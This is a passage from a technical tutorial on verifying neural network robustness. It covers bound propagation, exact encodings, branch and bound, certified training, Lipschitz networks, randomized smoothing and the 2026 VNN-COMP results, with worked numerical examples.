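The simplest form of bound propagation gives every neuron an interval that is certain to contain its value. It works through the network layer by layer:

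1. x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 2.2, and so does h1.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 1.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.2.
3. y is at least 0.8 − 1.2 − 0.25 = −0.65.

The method is sound because no input in the square can produce a value outside these intervals, and it takes little more work than running the network twice. But the lower bound of −0.65 does not prove acceptance. The calculation combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, although h1 is smallest when x1 is 0.65 and h2 is largest when x1 is 1.35. The intervals do not capture this shared dependence on x1. For a general distance ε, the lower bound is 0.75 − 4ε, so intervals prove acceptance only for distances below 0.1875, although the network accepts every input at distances below 0.375.

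### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. The only obstacle is the bend in the ReLU. Suppose that the number z going into a ReLU is known to lie between l and u. There are three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and its output is z.
- If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and its output is 0.
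- If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its output lies between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line connects the ReLU's values at l and u. For the lower line, α can be any number from 0 to 1. Replacing the ReLU with the region between these lines is called a relaxation, because it allows combinations of values that the real network cannot produce.

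In the example, h1 is always active and equals x1 + x2. The second neuron is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 1.2, so h2 is at most (6/7)·(x1 − x2 + 0.2). Since y contains h2 with a minus sign, the upper line gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (6/7)·(x1 − x2 + 0.2) − 0.25 = (1/7)·x1 + (13/7)·x2 − 0.421

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.65, 0.15), where it equals −0.05. This bound is much better than −0.65 but still does not prove acceptance. The point (0.65, 0.15) is not a counterexample either, because the network outputs 0.05 there. The relaxation gives a lower value because it allows h2 to be 0.6, whereas the real value is 0.5.

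Choosing α freely can tighten the upper bound on y over the square. With α = 0 the bound is 1.95, and with α = 1 it is 1.45, which is the true maximum. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α automatically, with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks. Every value of α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search can make the bound looser but not wrong.

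In deeper networks, the errors accumulate. Kwiatkowska and Zhang place a second hidden layer behind neurons like h1 and h2 and let both inputs range from −1 to 1. One neuron in the new layer receives h1 + 3·h2. Intervals give an upper bound of 8 for this sum and linear relaxation gives 7, while the true maximum is 6. The verifier needs such bounds to draw the lines for the new layer's ReLUs, so a loose bound in one layer leads to looser ones in the next.

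### Zonotopes

Another way to preserve dependence is to describe sets of values by shared noise terms, each of which may take any value from −1 to 1. Sets of this form are called zonotopes. For the square, write

x1 = 1 + 0.35·e1
x2 = 0.5 + 0.35·e2

Then x1 − x2 = 0.5 + 0.35·e1 − 0.35·e2, and x1 + x2 = 1.5 + 0.35·e1 + 0.35·e2. Both contain the same e1, so nothing is lost when the verifier later subtracts one from the other. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the bend between two parallel lines and adds a new noise term for the distance between them. Here both lines have slope 6/7, and rounding gives

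h2 = 0.514 + 0.3·e1 − 0.3·e2 + 0.086·e3
y = 0.736 + 0.05·e1 + 0.65·e2 − 0.086·e3

The lowest possible value of y is 0.736 − 0.05 − 0.65 − 0.086 = −0.05, the same as with linear relaxation, because the upper line is the same. The highest is 1.52, which is worse than the 1.45 that CROWN can reach, because the lower line must be parallel to the upper one.

Intervals and zonotopes are examples of abstract interpretation, the technique used above to bound tree ensembles. General polytopes, sets bounded by arbitrary flat faces, describe the possible values more precisely but take more computation.

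### Exact encodings

Intervals, linear relaxation and zonotopes are incomplete. Some methods avoid this by describing each ReLU exactly.

One of them uses mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for solving linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For h2, let z stand for x1 − x2 and add a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1:

h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 1.2·δ
h2 ≥ z and h2 ≤ z + 0.2·(1 − δ)

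If δ is 1, the second line forces h2 to equal z. If δ is 0, the first line forces h2 to equal 0, and z cannot be positive. The user adds the limits on the inputs, the formulas for h1 and y, and the requirement that y be at most 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then finds that no values satisfy all the constraints, which proves that the network accepts the whole square.

The numbers 1.2 and 0.2 come from the limits on z that the verifier computed beforehand. These limits strongly affect the running time. Solvers usually begin by allowing δ to be a fraction, which turns the exact description back into the relaxation with the sloping upper line. With the computed limits, the relaxation allows h2 to be at most 0.6 when z is 0.5. With limits of −10 and 10, it would allow h2 to be as high as 5.25. The tool MIPVerify therefore starts with intervals that are quick to compute and finds tighter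 limits only where they can help.

Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for solving linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the value before and one for the value after, and at first allows them to disagree. The search then works as follows:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
2. If some ReLU's "after" does not match its "before", change one of them.
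3. If this violates a linear constraint, repair it.
4. If the same ReLU has needed repair five times, split the problem into a case where it is active and one where it is inactive.

Suppose the search looks for an input in the square with y at most 0. It might try (0.65, 0.15), with 0.5 before the second ReLU and 0.55 after it. This gives y = 0, but the two values should be equal because a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Lowering the value after the ReLU to 0.5 raises y to 0.05. Increasing x1 to raise the value before it to 0.55 also increases h1, so y is again 0.05. After a few such attempts, the algorithm considers the ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. In the active case, y equals 2·x2 − 0.25, which is at least 0.05, and in the inactive case, y equals x1 + x2 − 0.25, which is at least 0.55. Since y is positive in both cases, no counterexample exists.

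Waiting to split helps because many splits are unnecessary. A solver that splits every ReLU into its two cases may have to examine 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the rest were tight enough to determine which case each was in. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the algorithm can undo the last three at once.

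*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours. Two of the solvers answered none of the queries, two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison provides little evidence of how fast Reluplex can prove that a query has none.

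### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers today combine fast but loose bounds with splitting. The general scheme, branch and bound, is simple:

1. Compute a lower bound on y for the current region. If it is above 0, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise look for a counterexample in the region. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise split the region into two parts and treat each in the same way.

For the square, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.05 on y, so the verifier splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is active and y equals 2·x2 − 0.25, which is at least 0.05. If x1 is smaller, h2 is 0 and y is at least 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.55. Both bounds are above 0, which proves acceptance. The split would not have helped with interval bounds, because in the active case they would still combine an h1 of 0.8 with an h2 of 1.2 and give −0.65.

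A verifier can also split the range of an input. Splitting x2 at 0.5 is enough here, because the second ReLU is always active in the lower half, and linear relaxation gives a bound of about 0.62 in the upper half. Splitting x1 at 1 leaves one half with a bound of −0.02, so another split is necessary. The verifier ReluVal splits the input that most strongly influences the output, which would be x2 here. BaBSR, a strategy for splitting ReLUs, estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound.

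Splitting a ReLU adds a constraint, such as x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Earlier verifiers passed these constraints to a linear programming solver, which is precise but slow. Ordinary bound propagation cannot take full account of them. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with an additional adjustable number β for each split. In the case where x1 − x2 is at most 0, adding β·(x1 − x2) can never increase the value as long as β is not negative, so

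y ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.25 + β·(x1 − x2)

With β = 0 the lower bound is 0.55, as before. With β = 1 the right-hand side becomes 2·x1 − 0.25, and the bound rises to 1.05, the true minimum in this case. The calculation uses the same matrix operations as ordinary bound propagation, so graphics processors can handle many cases in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster with this technique than with linear programming.

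The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both adjustable numbers with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also adds linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. If a user stops it early, the bounds computed so far are still valid, so it can also serve as an incomplete verifier.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it keeps splitting ReLUs and fully accounts for the split constraints. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, the same ReLUs are active for all the remaining inputs. The network is linear on such a set of inputs, called a linear region, so the verifier can find the network's exact minimum there.

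Some tools construct the linear regions themselves. In the example, the line x1 = x2 cuts the square into a triangle and a five-sided figure. A linear function on such a figure has its minimum at a corner, so the tool only needs to check the six distinct corners, where the lowest y is 0.05. SyReNN, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, does this for sets of inputs with few dimensions. Other methods work backwards from the output to find all inputs that lead to a given decision. For a distance of 0.4, the inputs that lead to "reject" form the strip where x2 is at most 0.125, which is 1/32 of the square. An engineer can then see the whole region where the network fails, rather than a single counterexample.

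| Method | Lower bound on y at distance 0.35 | Proves "accept" at distances below | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.65 | 0.1875 | No |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | −0.05 | 0.333 | No |
| Zonotopes | −0.05 | 0.333 | No |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.05 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Reluplex | Computes none, but rules out y ≤ 0 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Branch and bound with ReLU splits | 0.05 | 0.375 | Yes |

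### Why unstable neurons are expensive

The verifier can replace a neuron that is always active by z, and one that is always inactive by 0, without losing precision. Each unstable neuron makes the relaxation looser and may double the number of cases. In the small network, h2 becomes unstable only at distances above 0.25. Up to that distance, linear relaxation gives the exact minimum without splitting.

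Enlarging the allowed region widens the range of values each neuron can take, so more neurons become unstable. Katz and colleagues proved that a collision-avoidance network was locally robust at one input for five distances. The proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1.

The contest benchmark Relusplitter shows the effect more directly. Its designers take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. One can do this by hand with the small network. On the square, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 2.2, so the first ReLU is always active. Let t stand for x1 + x2 − 1.5 and replace h1 by

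ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) + 1.5

This always equals x1 + x2, but both new ReLUs are unstable. The best lower bound on y that linear relaxation can give falls from −0.05 to −0.30, although no output has changed. With three unstable neurons instead of one, a verifier may have to consider eight cases instead of two.

The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some training methods exploit this by producing networks whose neurons are mostly stable around the training examples.

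### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists to a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. To show that it is among the hardest problems in NP, they translated 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three entries. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The translation needs only a few components:

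- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is.
- A final neuron adds up all the clauses.

With n clauses and inputs of 0 or 1, the sum reaches n if and only if every clause holds. But network inputs can also be fractions, which must be excluded because they can bring the sum to n even when the clauses cannot all hold. An example needs only two entries per clause, although the problem with such clauses is too easy to use in a hardness proof. The clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all hold, since each choice of true and false violates one of them. But at a = b = 0.5, the two entries of every clause add up to 1, so the sum reaches 4.

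The component that Katz and colleagues give for this purpose does not work as printed. It adds ReLU(ε − a) and ReLU(a − 1 + ε), for a small number ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Every a between 0 and 1 satisfies this, including 0.5. To fix this, the network can compute the distance from each variable a to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is a − ReLU(2a − 1), and subtract these distances from the sum of the clauses. Its output can then reach n only if all inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. In the example, the output at a = b = 0.5 is now 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.

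The allowed inputs form a box of radius 0.5 around the point where all variables are 0.5. At this central point, the output is always below n. The formula has no solution if and only if the output stays below n throughout the box, so checking this is a local robustness problem. A verifier that could solve every such problem quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm can do that.

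NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a given network may still be easy to verify. The contest includes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. The organisers use it to find bugs in verifiers, because the correct answers are known in advance. Four tools solved all 100 problems in 2026.

### The ACAS Xu networks, then and now

The best-known test case for these methods is the set of neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft. The developers originally stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and there was concern that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. They tried replacing the table with one neural network, and later with 45 smaller ones to make it faster. Together, the smaller networks need less than three megabytes.

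Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

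In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex. Some concerned all or most of the networks, others only one. The results were mixed:

- The property that "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower held for 41 networks. The proofs took about 110 hours in total, and four more networks exceeded the time limit.
- Two properties forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks checked, at an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network.
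- A property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice for a distant intruder failed for 35 networks. The analysts later judged this acceptable, because the networks are strongly inclined to repeat their previous advisory.
- A property about large vertical separation failed for the one network checked. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.
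- Another property about large vertical separation remained undecided.

The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say its safeguards do not guarantee soundness. The properties also concern the networks' advice, not the movement of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for the table, to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

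The 2026 contest used the same networks and properties but extended four of the properties to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, including the property that was left undecided in 2017. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, a verifier from CEA-List, took at most six seconds on each of the first 55 problems in the published list.

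Part of this progress comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, whereas Reluplex was a proof of concept built on an open-source linear programming solver. The networks also have the unusual advantage of only five inputs, so a verifier can halve the range of every input and get just 32 smaller boxes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the same step would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

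## Can a network be built so that its robustness is easy to certify?

Image networks are hard to verify because they have thousands of inputs and many unstable neurons. Designers can make a network easier to certify by training it on guaranteed bounds, limiting how fast its output can change as its input changes, or replacing its single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input.

Researchers usually measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which they can also prove robustness at a fixed distance ε. This measure leaves out wrong decisions, which can be robust too, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). It also leaves out robust inputs for which nobody has found a proof, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust may be higher.

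### Training on guaranteed bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the answers are poor. If the small network should accept an input, a common choice is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−y))

At (1, 0.5), y is 0.75 and the loss is 0.39. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the worst input the attack finds. For a distance of 0.35, the attack finds an input where y = 0.05 and the loss is 0.67. Training this way often makes networks more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

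Certified training replaces the attack with a guaranteed lower bound on y. Interval bounds give −0.65 here, and thus a loss of 1.07. The true worst loss can't be higher than that. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training build on intervals. They are the loosest bounds, but training needs bounds for every example at every step, and intervals are cheap. If a layer's inputs have centres μ and half-widths r, its sums have

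centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|·r

where |W| is the weight table without its minus signs. With several classes, the score differences take the place of y, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out.

Suppose training may change only the weight w in the small network's output, y = h1 − w·h2 − 0.25. On the square of distance 0.35, the interval bound is 0.55 − 1.2·w. Lowering w from 1 to 0.4 raises the bound from −0.65 to 0.07, so interval analysis can now prove that the network accepts the whole square. The original network already did so, but intervals could not prove it. The change also affects decisions outside the square: the original network rejects (1, 0.1), while the new one accepts it with y = 0.49. If "reject" was correct there, the network has lost accuracy.

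Mixed losses reduce this damage. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and others published in 2024, uses a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ)·(loss at the attack's input) + λ·(loss from interval bounds)

With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.71. A small λ distorts the network less, but intervals alone then prove fewer decisions robust, so a stronger verifier must check the rest after training.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported results for six MTL-IBP networks. CNN-7 is a seven-layer image network, CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The table gives L∞ distances.

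| Data and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

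Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the ordinary one, but the time limit may explain this. If every timed-out task were a correct and robust decision, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the ordinary one 72.6%. The verifier's speed therefore limits what can be proved about certified training, even though the training was meant to make verification easier.

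The method also restricts the choice of network. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, notes that until very recently such bounds worked for few types of architecture.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Both distances are usually L2, the straight-line distance. If the network has a single output y, the decision cannot change within a distance of |y|/L. The small network's steepest slope is 2, so L = 2, and the certified radius at (1, 0.5) is 0.75/2 = 0.375. This is exactly the distance to the nearest rejected input. Computing it took one run of the network and one division.

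With several classes, let the margin M be the difference between the highest score and the runner-up. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the first score and raise the second by the same amount a. The margin then shrinks by 2a, while the list of scores moves a straight-line distance of √2·a. Moving the scores by one unit can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2. Moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most L·d, so the decision is safe as long as √2·L·d is less than M. The certified radius is

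M / (√2·L)

For a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, it is about 0.42.

The formula is useful only with a good value for L. One way to get a value is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. For the small network, both factors are √2, so the product is 2. The rewritten version with three ReLUs computes the same outputs on the square, but its layer factors are 2 and √3. Their product is 3.46, which reduces the certified radius to 0.22. In deep networks this error can grow with every layer.

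Designers therefore build the layers so that the product stays tight. Most use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or mirror their input without changing any length, so that L is 1 for each layer and for the whole network. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to achieve this:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but usually gets them only close to it.
- A fixed formula turns freely trained numbers into suitable weights.
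- The training program moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Even when L is 1, the loss has to make the margins large, for example by subtracting √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, so that correct predictions with small margins are still penalized.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

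Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid both attention and convolutions. They prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges of the image preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels with shifts, which it applies between multiplications by orthogonal matrices.

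Networks of this kind have grown to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters, trained partly on synthetic images, reached 92.7% standard accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 36/255. These figures are not comparable with those for MTL-IBP, which use L∞ distance. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, an L2 distance of 36/255 changes each value by only about 0.65/255. An L∞ distance of 2/255 allows every value to change by 2/255 at once, which amounts to an L2 distance of 111/255. At an L2 distance of 108/255, the network's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

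### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, however large. It runs f on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most frequent class. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many copies. Very few noisy copies land in a tiny adversarial region next to the input, so the region hardly affects the vote.

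Let p_A and p_B be the shares of the two most frequent classes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the certified L2 radius, which Cohen and others proved in 2019:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into 2.326 and 0.01 into −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is

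R = 0.25·(2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula is a form of Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that moving the input by a distance d changes each Φ⁻¹ value by at most d/σ, for any f. At d = 1.16, the leading class's value may have fallen from 2.326 to 0 and the runner-up's may have risen from −2.326 to 0, so the vote could be tied.

The certificate is statistical because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to the same class. If p_A were below 0.9931, the probability of this would be less than one in 1,000. Taking 0.9931 as the lower limit for p_A and the remainder as the upper limit for p_B gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91.

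Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. They argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high, and that reducing it takes many more copies. But if 100,000 copies agree, the permitted failure probability can be lowered from one in 1,000 to one in a million without adding copies, and the radius only falls from 1.91 to 1.82. Their objection to the amount of computation is harder to answer. Each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, so most studies test at most 1,000 images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250.

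The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network f may still change its decision after a tiny change to the input, so the protection requires running the vote for every prediction. Since a real vote uses finitely many copies, it can occasionally return a different class from g.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. One solution is to put a denoiser, often a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images), in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly and produces images unlike the classifier's training data, so they trained the classifier on the most harmful cases.

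Choosing σ is another difficulty. Small noise preserves accuracy but cannot certify large radii, since the certified radius is at most 3.8·σ even when all of 100,000 noisy copies are given the same class. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each input. A second smoothed network selects σ, and the certificate extends only as far as both the selected σ and the predicted class are certain to stay the same. This adds about 60% to the computation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 0.75.

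| | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | The network itself | The network itself | The vote, not the original network |
| Usual distance | L∞ | L2 | L2 |
| Kind of certificate | Proof | Proof | Correct with a chosen probability |
| Work per certificate | Little with intervals, sometimes over 1,000 seconds with branch and bound | One run | Thousands of runs or more |
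| Work per prediction | One run | One run | Many runs |
| Choice of network | Whatever the verifier supports | Special layers, no standard attention | Any classifier |

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

All three approaches reduce standard accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ordinary classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from is 88.6% accurate. The largest LipNeXt network is 57.0% accurate, with 41.2% certified at 36/255. A version trained for an L2 distance of 1 is 41.0% accurate, with 22.4% certified.

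Some loss is unavoidable if ε is so large that the correct decision itself changes within that distance. But if inputs of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a perfect classifier exists in principle. For two classes A and B, take

F(x) = ½·(distance from x to the nearest B − distance from x to the nearest A)

This function has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1. It is at least ε on every A and at most −ε on every B, so it classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain networks with L = 1 can come arbitrarily close to any single-output function with L = 1, including this one. A change of 2/255 in brightness hardly ever turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog, so most of the loss at such distances probably comes from the training methods and the limited data.

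The LipNeXt results support this. In the 256-million-parameter version, adding synthetic images raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 88.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. Under a fixed trade-off, they could not both have risen. Without the extra images, making the network even larger raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted the small training set.

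Raising certified accuracy with more data may take a lot of it, though. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If the 5% means percentage points and the trend continued, going from 70% to 90% would take sixteen times as much data.

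## Which networks and properties can be verified today?

VNN-COMP, the annual contest that began in 2020, provides the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues published the results for every problem.

### The rules

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Research groups and companies propose problems in sets called benchmarks. They also choose the time limits, which should total at most six hours per benchmark, though two benchmarks exceeded this. The limit was 20 seconds for each of 1,080 problems about sentences, and averaged 20 minutes for the 18 problems about the largest image network.

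A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The remaining six benchmarks, with 245 problems, formed an extended track.

The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Participants can choose 64 processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one. The eight best tools of 2026 all ran on a machine with 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

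A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. Tools get no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark of 12 control problems count as much as the 1,080 sentence problems. The highest possible total is 2,400.

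| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, solved 94% of the problems. Of the 209 it left open, 205 come from seven benchmarks of image networks, including 77 from vision transformers alone. Across the other 17 benchmarks, which include aircraft advisories, controllers, power grids and databases, it left only four problems open.

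An engineer cannot use the 94% to judge how likely a new problem is to be solvable, because the designers select problems for difficulty. For two benchmarks of photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images for which plain CROWN could prove robustness. For the MTL-IBP networks described above, three in every ten problems were ones that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. It solved 38 of these 60 problems in the contest. On the other hand, participants know many of the benchmarks from earlier years and can tune their tools to them.

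### How many problems are easy?

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple partly to find out how many problems can be solved with a simple method. It relies on CROWN bounds and never splits a problem into cases, yet it solved 46% of the problems without using a graphics processor. More than half of the problems it solved came from the sentence benchmark, and it solved 32% of the rest.

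SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The more complicated methods therefore help largely by proving that no counterexample exists. The difference also varies between benchmarks. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems about a malware classifier, so that benchmark can hardly measure further progress. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as expected from the designers' selection, but it did find 68 counterexamples.

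### A verifier written with an AI assistant

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, mostly with the Claude Opus 4.8 model. The tool combines known techniques, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors, which they call "maybe new". Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the regular track. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

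This result shows that experts with an AI assistant can quickly turn published techniques into a competitive verifier. It does not show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak had worked on verifiers for years and helps to organise the contest. The code of α,β-CROWN and many of the benchmarks were also public, so the developers could compare results and find mistakes. Most of the techniques were already known, so the result does not show that the assistant invented a better method. The verifier gave no wrong answers in the contest, but passing this test does not prove that it is sound.

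### Why the number of parameters misleads

A network's number of parameters (its weights and biases) is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify, though people often use this number to describe its size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 823 |
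| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 92 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 33 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 0 |

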